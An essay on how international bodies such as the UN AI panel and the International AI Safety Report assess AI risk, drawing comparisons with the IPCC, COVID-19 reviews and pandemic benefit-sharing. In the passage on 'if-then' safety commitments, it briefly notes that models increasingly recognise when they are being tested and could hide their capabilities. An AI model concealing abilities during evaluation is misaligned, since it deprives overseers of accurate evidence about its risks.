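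The February report's more general description of AI's abilities as "jagged" has lasted better. Bengio and colleagues meant that models do some hard things well and fail at others that look simpler. For the November update, METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models may be closing the gap in evaluation design, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below.

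### Acting early or waiting

Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. This evidence dilemma is especially difficult in AI because models change within months, while evidence of their effects may take years to gather.

The main reason to act early is that some harm cannot be undone. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a parliament can repeal a pointless rule. Delay can also make action harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed in 1980 that nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and that it is hard to change by the time those effects are clear. The missing evidence may also never appear if nobody has to produce it. Stephen Casper, David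 Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell therefore argued in 2025 that the first AI rules should help governments find and study risks. They pointed out that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

Those who prefer to wait doubt that a bad rule is easy to repeal once companies and agencies have organised themselves around it. An early rule may also aim at the wrong thing. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Developers soon found that they could also improve models by giving them more computing time to answer, and Bengio and colleagues reported that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. The EU can adjust the threshold, but only after it notices the change. Some measures could also increase the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor,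 computer scientists then both at Princeton, argued in 2025 that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They preferred defences that would help in many possible futures.

The case for waiting depends on the measure and on what a delay would reveal. A duty to report incidents costs little, is easy to drop, and produces evidence, so there is not much reason to delay it. A long-term ban or an elaborate licensing system needs stronger justification. Six months of testing may show whether a model can write working attack code, but it probably won't settle how the model affects employment.

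Some developers try to soften the dilemma with "if-then" commitments, in which a company names in advance a test result and the safeguard it will add if a model produces it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Developers can also lift a precaution if the fear behind it turns out to be wrong, as with the safeguards against biological misuse that several of them added that year. But the method relies on tests that detect dangerous abilities, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UN panel warns that a model could then hide what it can do.

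### What COVID-19 showed about speed

AI is not the only subject that has moved faster than its assessments. In 2020 health bodies had to assess a new disease with almost no research to draw on, and a field known for slow, careful reviews sped up within weeks.

In the first ten months of the pandemic, researchers released more than 125,000 papers on COVID-19, about a quarter of them as preprints, which journals have not yet reviewed. Review teams also took shortcuts. In a rapid review, one person may screen the studies instead of the usual two, or the team may search fewer databases. Cochrane's rapid review on quarantine, published in early April 2020, drew on 29 studies. Most were mathematical models, and many concerned older coronaviruses. The reviewers found that quarantine probably helped but had low confidence in the evidence.

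Living reviews let teams publish early and correct themselves later. In May 2020, Cochrane reviewers looked at treating COVID-19 with blood plasma from people who had recovered from it. They found eight studies with 32 patients in total and could conclude almost nothing. They kept searching, and a year later they had a dozen randomised trials and were confident that plasma did not reduce deaths among people with moderate or severe illness. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised plasma for emergency use in August 2020, before the reviewers reached that conclusion.

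Releasing results quickly saved lives when the underlying study was good. In June 2020 the British team running the RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. British hospitals could start using it the same day, before the team had released a paper.

It also let in serious errors. In March 2020 a French team reported, from a study of 36 patients, that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine helped to clear the virus. A journal accepted the paper within a day of receiving it. The US authorised the drug for emergency use that month, then withdrew the authorisation in June as larger trials found no benefit. Later that year an Egyptian team posted a preprint reporting far fewer deaths among patients who took the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. Andrew Hill and colleagues pooled it with other trials and found 56% fewer deaths.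 In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found copied text and inconsistent numbers in the preprint, and the server withdrew it. When Hill's group excluded suspect and low-quality trials, they no longer found a clear benefit.

Full peer review did not reliably keep out unsound studies. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 patients that linked hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, and WHO paused part of a trial because of it. The journal retracted the study two weeks after publication because Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, would not let independent reviewers examine them.

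Caution led to mistakes as well. WHO told the public in March 2020 that the virus was not airborne, although the evidence did not settle the question. It did not say clearly until 2021 that the virus could spread through the air in poorly ventilated rooms. In the meantime, it could have advised people to open windows, with very little downside.

Living reviews worked for COVID-19 because new studies usually addressed the same question as old ones. Plasma was much the same treatment in 2021 as in 2020, so reviewers could combine the trials. But changes in the virus did change some answers. WHO recommended two antibody treatments between September 2021 and January 2022, then advised strongly against both in September 2022 because they probably no longer worked against the new variants.

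AI capabilities are more like the antibody treatments than like plasma. A reviewer who pools a 2024 study of one model with a 2026 study of its successor may get an average that describes neither. Living reviews suit questions that outlast any one model, such as whether chatbots harm teenagers' mental health or how AI affects hiring. For capabilities, it makes more sense for evaluators to repeat the same tests on each new model and replace them when they become too easy.

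### Faster AI assessments

When the first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, models trained to reason step by step were new. By October every major developer was training its models this way, and Bengio and colleagues published a short supplement, called a Key Update, explaining that a single annual report could not capture the pace of change. It reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. A second Key Update in November covered risk management.

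The October figure was also soon out of date. By the spring of 2026 the best FrontierMath score was 88%, according to the UN panel. The observation that progress no longer depended mainly on larger training runs held up better, and was more useful to a legislator choosing how to define a risky model.

The UN panel plans to revise its preliminary report during the year and publish thematic briefs as developments arise. This should reduce the lag, but the briefs, unlike living reviews, don't have a question and search method fixed in advance. AI assessors mostly decide as they go which developments deserve an update. They could commit to more in advance, for example by promising a new brief whenever models pass a stated score on a dangerous task.

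Both AI bodies also rely on work that no journal has reviewed, including METR's measurements and developers' system cards. Peer review is slow compared with AI progress. Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in May get a decision in September, and at its current pace METR's horizon doubles in that time. The conference's reviews are also inconsistent. In 2021 its organisers sent the same papers to two separate committees, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

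Access to data can make up for some of the missing review, as it did in the pandemic. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can redo its calculations, and in March 2026 it corrected one of its own errors. Even so, ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for more data to check whether stronger programmers had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the trend. Outsiders usually cannot check a system card this way. Assessors who cite unreviewed work should therefore state the model tested, the date, and whether anyone outside the developer could check the work.

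### Findings that stay true for longer

If an assessment's main figures go out of date within months, governments might learn as much from the news. An old assessment could even do harm if officials take its low scores as a reason not to worry. These are good reasons not to fill a long report with benchmark results, but much weaker reasons to leave out findings about people and institutions.

How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what would make it false. A new model can disprove a claim that AI cannot do something. A finding that a ministry cannot supervise AI lasts longer, because building that ability takes money, staff and usually years. Similarly, the number of AI users changes faster than their distribution. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems in February 2026, and by July the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI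 at over a billion. Both found adoption very uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Who gets hurt also seems to change slowly. The UN panel reports that the vast majority of targets of deepfake pornography, which puts real people's faces into sexual images, are women. Deeptrace, a security company, found the same pattern in 2019, when the tools were far cruder. A government can therefore help victims without knowing which image generator is currently the best.

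The same is true of institutions. The UN panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. It adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the technology. The panel also describes an Indian programme that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The programme prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified, and a more accurate model would still need that network.

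Some findings fall in between. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A developer could reduce this problem in its next release, so assessors would need to repeat the tests before relying on the finding.

A minister cannot tell from slow-ageing findings whether this month's model needs new safeguards. An assessment body therefore has a good reason to publish on two schedules. Findings about harms and institutions can go into a long report with full review, because a year's delay does little to reduce their value. Capability figures belong in short, dated notes that state when readers should stop relying on them.

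## Few countries host frontier developers

An assessment body depends on evidence from developers, and few governments can order a developer to hand it over. The EU can now do so for models sold in Europe, but otherwise this power belongs mainly to the developers' host countries. A country can run large data centres, make chips, employ many AI researchers or have tens of millions of AI users without having this power.

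### Developers, data centres, chips and users

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives national figures for models and for computing power in 2025.

| | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Computing power in the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The count of models better indicates where developers are based, though some notable models are not among the most capable. Stanford HAI counted 95 models for the same year, not 107, and The Next Web (2026) reports that 50 of them were American and 30 Chinese. On either count, the United States produced a little over half and China about a third.

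The computing figures show where the machines are. They match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose data run to early 2025 and cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

A data centre's location does not determine who owns or uses it. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A government can tax or inspect a data centre on its territory, but the company training a model there may answer to another government.

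Chipmaking is concentrated in different places. According to the UN panel, three companies each have at least 80% of the world market for one step: ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Taiwan's TSMC produces the most advanced chips, and the American company NVIDIA designs AI chips. Frontier AI therefore depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan, although neither hosts a frontier developer.

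Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between the activities of a country's companies and the activities on its territory. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position linked to its companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection by itself gives a government control.

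AI researchers and users are spread more widely than frontier developers. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita. India has an enormous number of chatbot users, but its government cannot inspect OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British court could order its staff there to produce documents. But its parent company, Alphabet, is in California, and an American order to Alphabet could reach the same models, which gives the United States more power over DeepMind than the United Kingdom has.

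### The bargaining argument

Poorer countries gained influence in climate and health partly because they had something richer countries needed. Assessing a frontier model doesn't seem to require anything comparable from them. If both claims are true, a place in an AI assessment should give these countries less influence than a place in the IPCC or at WHO.

Several examples from climate support the first claim. Governments cannot limit warming without cuts by China and India, large emitters that the climate treaty classes as developing countries. In 2008 Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion to slow the clearing of the Amazon. Forecasters everywhere need weather readings from Africa and the Pacific, and a fund that UN agencies created in 2021 pays poorer countries to collect and share them.

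Such assets mostly gave countries influence over treaties and money, not over the wording of IPCC reports, but the two are connected. In 1989, the IPCC set up a special committee on developing countries' participation. Governments were then preparing to negotiate a climate treaty, and they needed developing countries to sign it, and so to trust the science behind it.

Some countries gained influence with almost nothing to trade. Small island states, which produce less than 1% of the world's emissions, campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C. In 2015 the Paris climate conference adopted that limit as a goal and invited the IPCC to write a special report on it. The islands were hard to ignore because they acted as a bloc, had an obvious moral claim, and negotiated under a consensus rule. Having something to trade therefore explains only part of the influence that poorer countries have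 had.

### Indonesia's flu samples

Health has the clearest case of a developing country using something it held as leverage. For decades, national laboratories had sent flu viruses to WHO's surveillance network free of charge. The network's scientists tracked how the viruses changed and chose strains for vaccines, which manufacturers could use without owing the supplying countries anything. In 2006 Indonesia was among the countries worst hit by H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

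Late that year Indonesia stopped sending samples, reportedly in response to an Australian company's vaccine made from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the supplying countries. Indonesia objected that developing countries gave away viruses and then could not afford the products made from them.

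The refusal alarmed other governments, because WHO's network could not follow the virus or update its tests properly without Indonesian samples. Indonesia and WHO issued a joint statement in February 2007, but it settled little. In March the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines, but Indonesia did not change its position. In May, after last-minute negotiations, the World Health Assembly asked WHO's director-general to propose fair ways of sharing both viruses and vaccines, and to set up a vaccine stockpile.

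Both sides appealed to international law. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the samples, drawing on principles from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that lets countries control access to their genetic resources. Fidler thought the treaty was a poor fit because its purpose is conservation, which nobody wants for H5N1. The United States argued that WHO's new health regulations, due to take effect that June, would oblige countries to share samples. But the regulations mention only "public health information", and it was debatable whether that included virus samples. Western governments also feared that giving in to "viral blackmail" would set a precedent, according to *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests*.

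Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, as *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* records, but the dispute continued. In 2009 another flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic, and rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine. Two years later WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

#### What the framework delivered

The framework relies on two standard contracts, which *Navigating the policy landscape* describes. One covers transfers between laboratories in WHO's network. The other is a binding agreement between WHO and a company outside the network, which promises benefits in return for virus samples. A vaccine maker typically commits to donate at least 10% of its production during a pandemic to WHO or reserve it for WHO at an affordable price, according to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*. Manufacturers also make yearly payments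 based on their flu vaccine sales. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* notes that the payments are voluntary but most companies make them.

*Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) reports that WHO had signed 17 of these supply agreements by July 2026. The manufacturers involved would make an estimated 87% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine, and WHO would receive about 11% of total production, or at best about 940 million doses in the first year. WHO has also collected more than $350 million from manufacturers and spent it on preparations in 86 countries. Some of that money helped health agencies learn to license vaccines, and 47 of the 48 countries that received this help later licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine.

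The money has arrived, but the vaccine doses are only promised. No flu pandemic has tested the agreements since 2011, and Rawlings and colleagues, who work for WHO, accept that countries could block vaccine exports, as some did during COVID-19. The framework's definition of biological materials also leaves out genetic sequences, so a company that can design a vaccine from a downloaded sequence may never need to request a virus sample.

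#### The missing annex

COVID-19 fell outside the framework, which covers only flu. Rawlings and colleagues report that after a year of vaccination, rich countries had fully vaccinated 70% of their people, and low-income countries 4%. WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The agreement cannot take effect until the annex is done, and in May 2026 the members gave themselves another year to finish it.

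Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of samples and raw data, and to give manufacturers access only after they sign binding contracts. The EU prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several levels of access. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that developing countries also want standard contracts written into the annex, which the EU opposes. Buder describes a narrower gap, in which both proposals include binding contracts but the EU does not want to impose every obligation from the earliest stages of research, when it is unclear whether anyone will sell a product.

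The talks were still going on in November 2026. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, called access and benefit sharing "two inseparable pillars". The round ended without an annex, and governments recommitted to finishing it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

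#### How much leverage samples give

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that samples are an unreliable source of leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and nobody can easily prove which sample they used. In 2016, for example, Brazil's laws were slowing foreign access to Zika virus, but once the virus reached Puerto Rico, US government scientists could collect it there and no longer needed to negotiate, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. Love would enforce benefit sharing when a company asks to license and sell its product, because governments have more power over manufacturers at that point.

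Pakistan, speaking for its WHO region, disagreed at the November talks. Cullinan quotes its delegate as saying that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. In an outbreak, a delay of even a few weeks can lead to more deaths, so a country whose samples arrive first still has something to offer.

Indonesia's refusal worked, as far as it did, because scientists could not easily get current Indonesian strains elsewhere, the government could physically withhold them, and people in rich countries feared catching the virus. A country hoping to trade something for influence over AI can test it against these conditions.

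### What countries without developers hold

Minerals are an obvious source of leverage, since chipmakers cannot do without them. But Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, so the country with the most leverage already hosts frontier developers. Some poorer countries also have minerals to withhold. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and it halted exports in February 2025 to raise the price, then replaced the ban with quotas. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and a government with this kind of leverage would probably ask for money or a refinery before asking for more say in a scientific report.

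A government has some leverage before a data centre is built, when it can ask the developer for a share of the computing power in return for land and electricity. But the developer can usually build elsewhere. Even a Gulf state with cheap energy and plenty of capital needs American permission to import the best American chips.

The people who label training data have less to bargain with. In 2021 and 2022, a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, to help train ChatGPT to avoid such material. Companies can move this work easily. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped operating in Kenya. Labellers know things that would be useful to an assessor, such as what a developer asked them to filter out and what it let through. But that knowledge belongs to individuals,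 many of whom have signed confidentiality agreements, and their governments cannot bargain with it.

Language data looks more like a virus sample. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI developers have covered only a small fraction of them. The UN panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of recorded speech, refused to give them to technology companies, and used them to build its own speech-recognition tool. OpenAI still trained Whisper, a speech model it released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku Media could withhold its own recordings, but it could not stop developers from getting Māori speech elsewhere, just as Brazil could not withhold the Zika virus.

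Te Hiku did at least end up with a working tool. Countries also seem to benefit from being able to make something from what they hold, because it gives them an alternative to a bad deal. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* connects Brazil's stronger position in talks on benefit sharing to its public investment in health and drug production.

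#### Evidence of harm

Local evidence of how AI harms people is the closest counterpart to a flu sample, because assessors need it to assess the risk. The UN panel reports that most evidence on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-speaking settings. Its example is a scam in East Africa that might combine AI with mobile-money services and local languages. A tester in California probably wouldn't think of such a scam. Police files, hospital records and complaints to a phone company would show how often it happens, and a government could withhold some of this evidence.

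Assessing the harm AI does in everyday use therefore requires contributions from poorer countries. Other questions require far less from them. To find out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, for example, an evaluator needs the model, skilled staff and a secure place to work, all of which a country that hosts frontier developers can supply.

Even where assessors need local evidence, withholding it would put little pressure on rich countries. People in London were afraid of H5N1 because it could have reached them within days. They have less reason to fear a fraud that depends on a Kenyan payment system, and withholding evidence of it would mainly hurt Kenyans. A government would probably gain more by publishing such evidence, since an assessor who ignored it would look careless.

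#### Markets

Most countries' strongest leverage over frontier developers is the power to restrict sales to their citizens. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there, then restored it about a month later with new privacy notices and controls. In July 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta suspended some of its AI tools in Brazil, but by the end of August it had agreed to tell users more about how it uses their posts and to make it easier for them to opt out.

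Italy and Brazil host no frontier developer on the scale of OpenAI or Meta, and they did not need a rare resource to issue their orders. Both used the kind of power Love recommends for medicines. The orders concerned privacy, but a government could in principle make sales conditional on safety evidence, as the EU has begun to do.

This works best for large markets with capable regulators. If a country of two million people tells a developer to open its files, the developer may leave, and the inhabitants would lose a useful service. Small countries could reduce this risk by setting common terms, as the EU's members do. The threat is of little use to any regulator against an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded it can keep using it if the developer leaves.

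The bargaining argument therefore holds for a small, poor country acting alone, especially on questions about dangerous capabilities. It is weaker for a country the size of Brazil or India, or for a group of smaller countries, because developers want customers there more than the argument assumes.

### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

Strictly speaking, benefit sharing gives something back to those who supplied what others needed. Most proposals for AI don't limit the benefits to those who contributed. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, and the UN panel thinks this fund and other joint financing may help countries pool the data, money, computing power, energy and talent they need. The panel also suggests giving local developers computing credits and preferential access to models. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which companies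 would promise to give away part of their profits if AI made them extraordinarily rich.

These proposals could do a lot of good, but they don't oblige anyone to give a country something in return for its contribution. A donor can cut a grant when its priorities change. Cullinan reported that Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries in the pandemic talks, said no country wants its response to depend "on charity".

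The Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty Indonesia had invoked, offers a closer model. Its members created the Cali Fund to collect money from companies that profit from digital genetic sequences. A draft decision in the Convention's October 2026 document, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirms indicative rates of 1% of a contributing company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. At the 0.1% rate, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million a year.

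The Cali Fund's approach suits AI because companies can pay without anyone tracing a product to a particular sequence. Tracing a chatbot's answer to the Swahili websites it learned from would be just as hard. A similar fund for AI would have the same weaknesses. The Cali Fund's rates are only indicative, and the draft still sought views from governments and others on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequence data. AI companies would also argue over what counts as use of training data, with much more money at stake.

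Money alone would not give a country influence over an assessment or access to unreleased models. A country that wants access would have to negotiate for it, for example by requiring a developer to admit local evaluators as a condition of a large public contract.

### What host states can refuse

Host states have a different kind of power, as the vote on the UN panel's members showed. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

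The United States lost the vote by a wide margin, and the panel went ahead with two American members. A host country therefore cannot stop other governments from setting up an assessment. But those 117 governments could not give the panel a right to inspect OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Assembly has no authority over private companies in California. The American government could legally require developers to help the panel. It could also use security grounds to restrict what they share with foreigners, and such a rule might well cover a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks.

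Losing American cooperation would harm AI risk assessment more than climate assessment. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC too. The panel could lose money, staff and perhaps some American data, but scientists in other countries can still measure the same atmosphere. If American developers stopped cooperating with outside evaluators, no other country could supply evidence on their unreleased models.

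China's vote in favour does not guarantee access to Chinese developers either, because it created no new duty for DeepSeek or Alibaba to share their files. Outsiders can study China's open-weight models without the Chinese government's permission, but the training records and internal tests remain in China.

Hosting developers also does not make a country self-sufficient. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, partly because of American export controls. China is also 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Countries with no frontier developer and few chips are even more dependent. The UN panel warns that a supplier could coerce them by threatening to withdraw computing power. It also notes that nobody can revoke an open-weight model once a country has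 its own copy.

### Fewer governments to persuade

The same concentration could make an agreement on access easier. If the United States and China both required developers to give independent evaluators access, the rule would cover nearly all frontier models. In the IPCC's plenary, by contrast, a handful of the many delegations can hold up the text. The small number of companies making ozone-destroying chemicals also helped governments reach agreement in the 1980s.

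Chips make such a rule easier to check. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed existing proposals and found that most would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, so governments can count them and deny them to a country that breaks the rules. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could order a pause.

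Smuggling makes chips harder to count than this suggests. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million NVIDIA H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The Netherlands and Taiwan would also have to help control the supply, so it would take closer to half a dozen governments than two.

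Having few parties also makes each one harder to replace. A climate agreement can survive the loss of a medium-sized emitter, but an AI agreement that lost the United States or China would leave out a large share of frontier models. Each government may fear that openness would help the other catch up. A small number of parties would leave negotiators with fewer people to satisfy, but it would not make the United States and China more willing to trust each other.

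The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing is a partial precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and more than 100 other countries later joined. France and China, which were newer to nuclear weapons, refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a country outside it came to host a frontier developer.

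Countries without nuclear weapons had little say in the 1963 treaty, but they could still challenge nuclear tests afterwards. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout from its tests in the Pacific, and France announced the following year that it would move its tests underground. Australia and New Zealand had measured the fallout with their own instruments, without needing French permission. A government that wanted to make a similar case about an unreleased AI model would first have to ask the developer for the evidence.

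## Panel seats and government approval

Wider participation in an assessment panel can add legitimacy, meaning that governments accept the findings as a fair basis for decisions. It can also add knowledge, meaning that the findings become more accurate or more complete, although a panel seat does not entitle anyone to a developer's files. An assessment can have either one without the other. For example, five engineers from one AI company could write an excellent account of a model's dangers that most governments would ignore, while 195 governments could agree on a summary that contains almost no useful information.

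### Seats and the people who fill them

Balanced seats can give a climate report legitimacy because a government finds it harder to dismiss a report as foreign when its own scientists helped write it. They can also add knowledge, because authors from more places know about research and local conditions that others overlook. For *A Model at its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors. Several were unhappy that senior male physical scientists from rich countries had steered so much of the work, which they thought pushed some regions to the margins and made the findings harder to put into practice. Recent cycles had brought in more women, younger scientists and people from the global South, but some interviewees said that senior authors and fluent English speakers still dominated the meetings. The sample is small, and six of the nine worked in Europe, but the complaint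 fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that some IPCC authors had no assistants and no access to the journals. Adding an author from a country may reassure its government at once, but it improves the report only if that author has the time and support to contribute.

Seats on an AI panel can give it legitimacy in the same way, because governments care who holds them. The seats can also add knowledge about local harms, but not about unreleased models.

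The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI allows no more than two members per nationality, which has spread its seats widely. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*, and the 40 members include 19 women and people from all five UN regions. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda among the experts' countries, and an Ethiopian member brings the number of seats held by Africans to at least five. Saint Kitts and Nevis has one seat, the same number as Japan.

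Under this rule, the five best-represented countries have eight of the 40 seats, or 20%. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions was less balanced. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India supplied 88 of its 237 authors, or 37%, according to figures in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026).

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the UN rule counts nationality while Crippa and Bayer count the country where an author works. For AI, a member's employer is often more revealing than either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies, although only two members are American. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names Joelle Barral of Google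 DeepMind, who is French, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of a Microsoft lab, who is Ethiopian. One seat can therefore add to both a panel's geographical balance and its ties with industry.

Four of the AI panel's 40 members, or 10%, are from industry. In the IPCC's mitigation report, 6% of authors worked in the private sector, some of them for Saudi Aramco and Chevron. The difference is modest, but the AI panel has fewer outside sources for checking what its industry members say.

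### Travel funds

The IPCC's travel fund helps authors attend drafting sessions, where they can contribute knowledge. It also helps government delegates attend plenaries, where their presence adds legitimacy because a government with no delegate there has no say in the final wording.

The UN panel has little travel to fund and no approval plenary for government delegates to attend. Paying for members' travel can therefore add some knowledge but little legitimacy. A paid research assistant would probably help a member at a poorly funded university more than another flight would.

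Government delegates do meet at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where the panel presents its annual report. The first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN plans the next for New York in 2027. The panel's preliminary report was released on 1 July, five days before the Geneva session opened, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Paying the fares of officials from small ministries would do more for legitimacy at this forum, provided the officials have time to read the report first.

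### How line-by-line approval works

Line-by-line approval mainly gives a summary legitimacy, because officials who have bargained over a sentence cannot easily disown it later. Bremer and Wagner think getting every participating government to agree on the state of climate science is arguably a greater achievement than reporting the science. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, adds that once governments have endorsed a summary, they should not reopen its content in the UN climate talks.

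Government review can add a little knowledge too. Before the plenary on the 2022 mitigation summary, American officials asked why solar panels had only half of onshore wind's share of the electricity market when the two had about the same capacity. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity from the same capacity.

Bargaining could also damage a text. The main protection is that the summary must not contradict the long report it is based on. An author who faces an unreasonable request can point to the relevant chapter, and Bommasani notes that scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

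Government approval therefore needs public evidence that can settle arguments, findings that will still be true when the negotiation ends, and a forum where governments use the agreed text. AI meets these conditions unevenly. An author cannot refute a delegate by citing a passage that a company has redacted. A sentence about what models can do may be out of date before the delegates agree on it, though one about weak regulators would probably still be accurate. The Global Dialogue is only a limited forum, because it cannot make rules.

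Approval by consensus would also let the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members, hold up any sentence about American developers, and China could do the same for sentences about Chinese developers. Acceptance by these two governments matters most because their countries are the main hosts of AI developers. Their acceptance would mean more if they had approved the text, but requiring approval would make the text harder to finish.

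### Political influence on IPCC summaries

Critics of government approval worry that it lowers risk estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Participants saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would compare risk models built by separate groups. But they thought the IPCC's consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. They expected an AI body to face similar pressure, since frontier developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their systems' risks.

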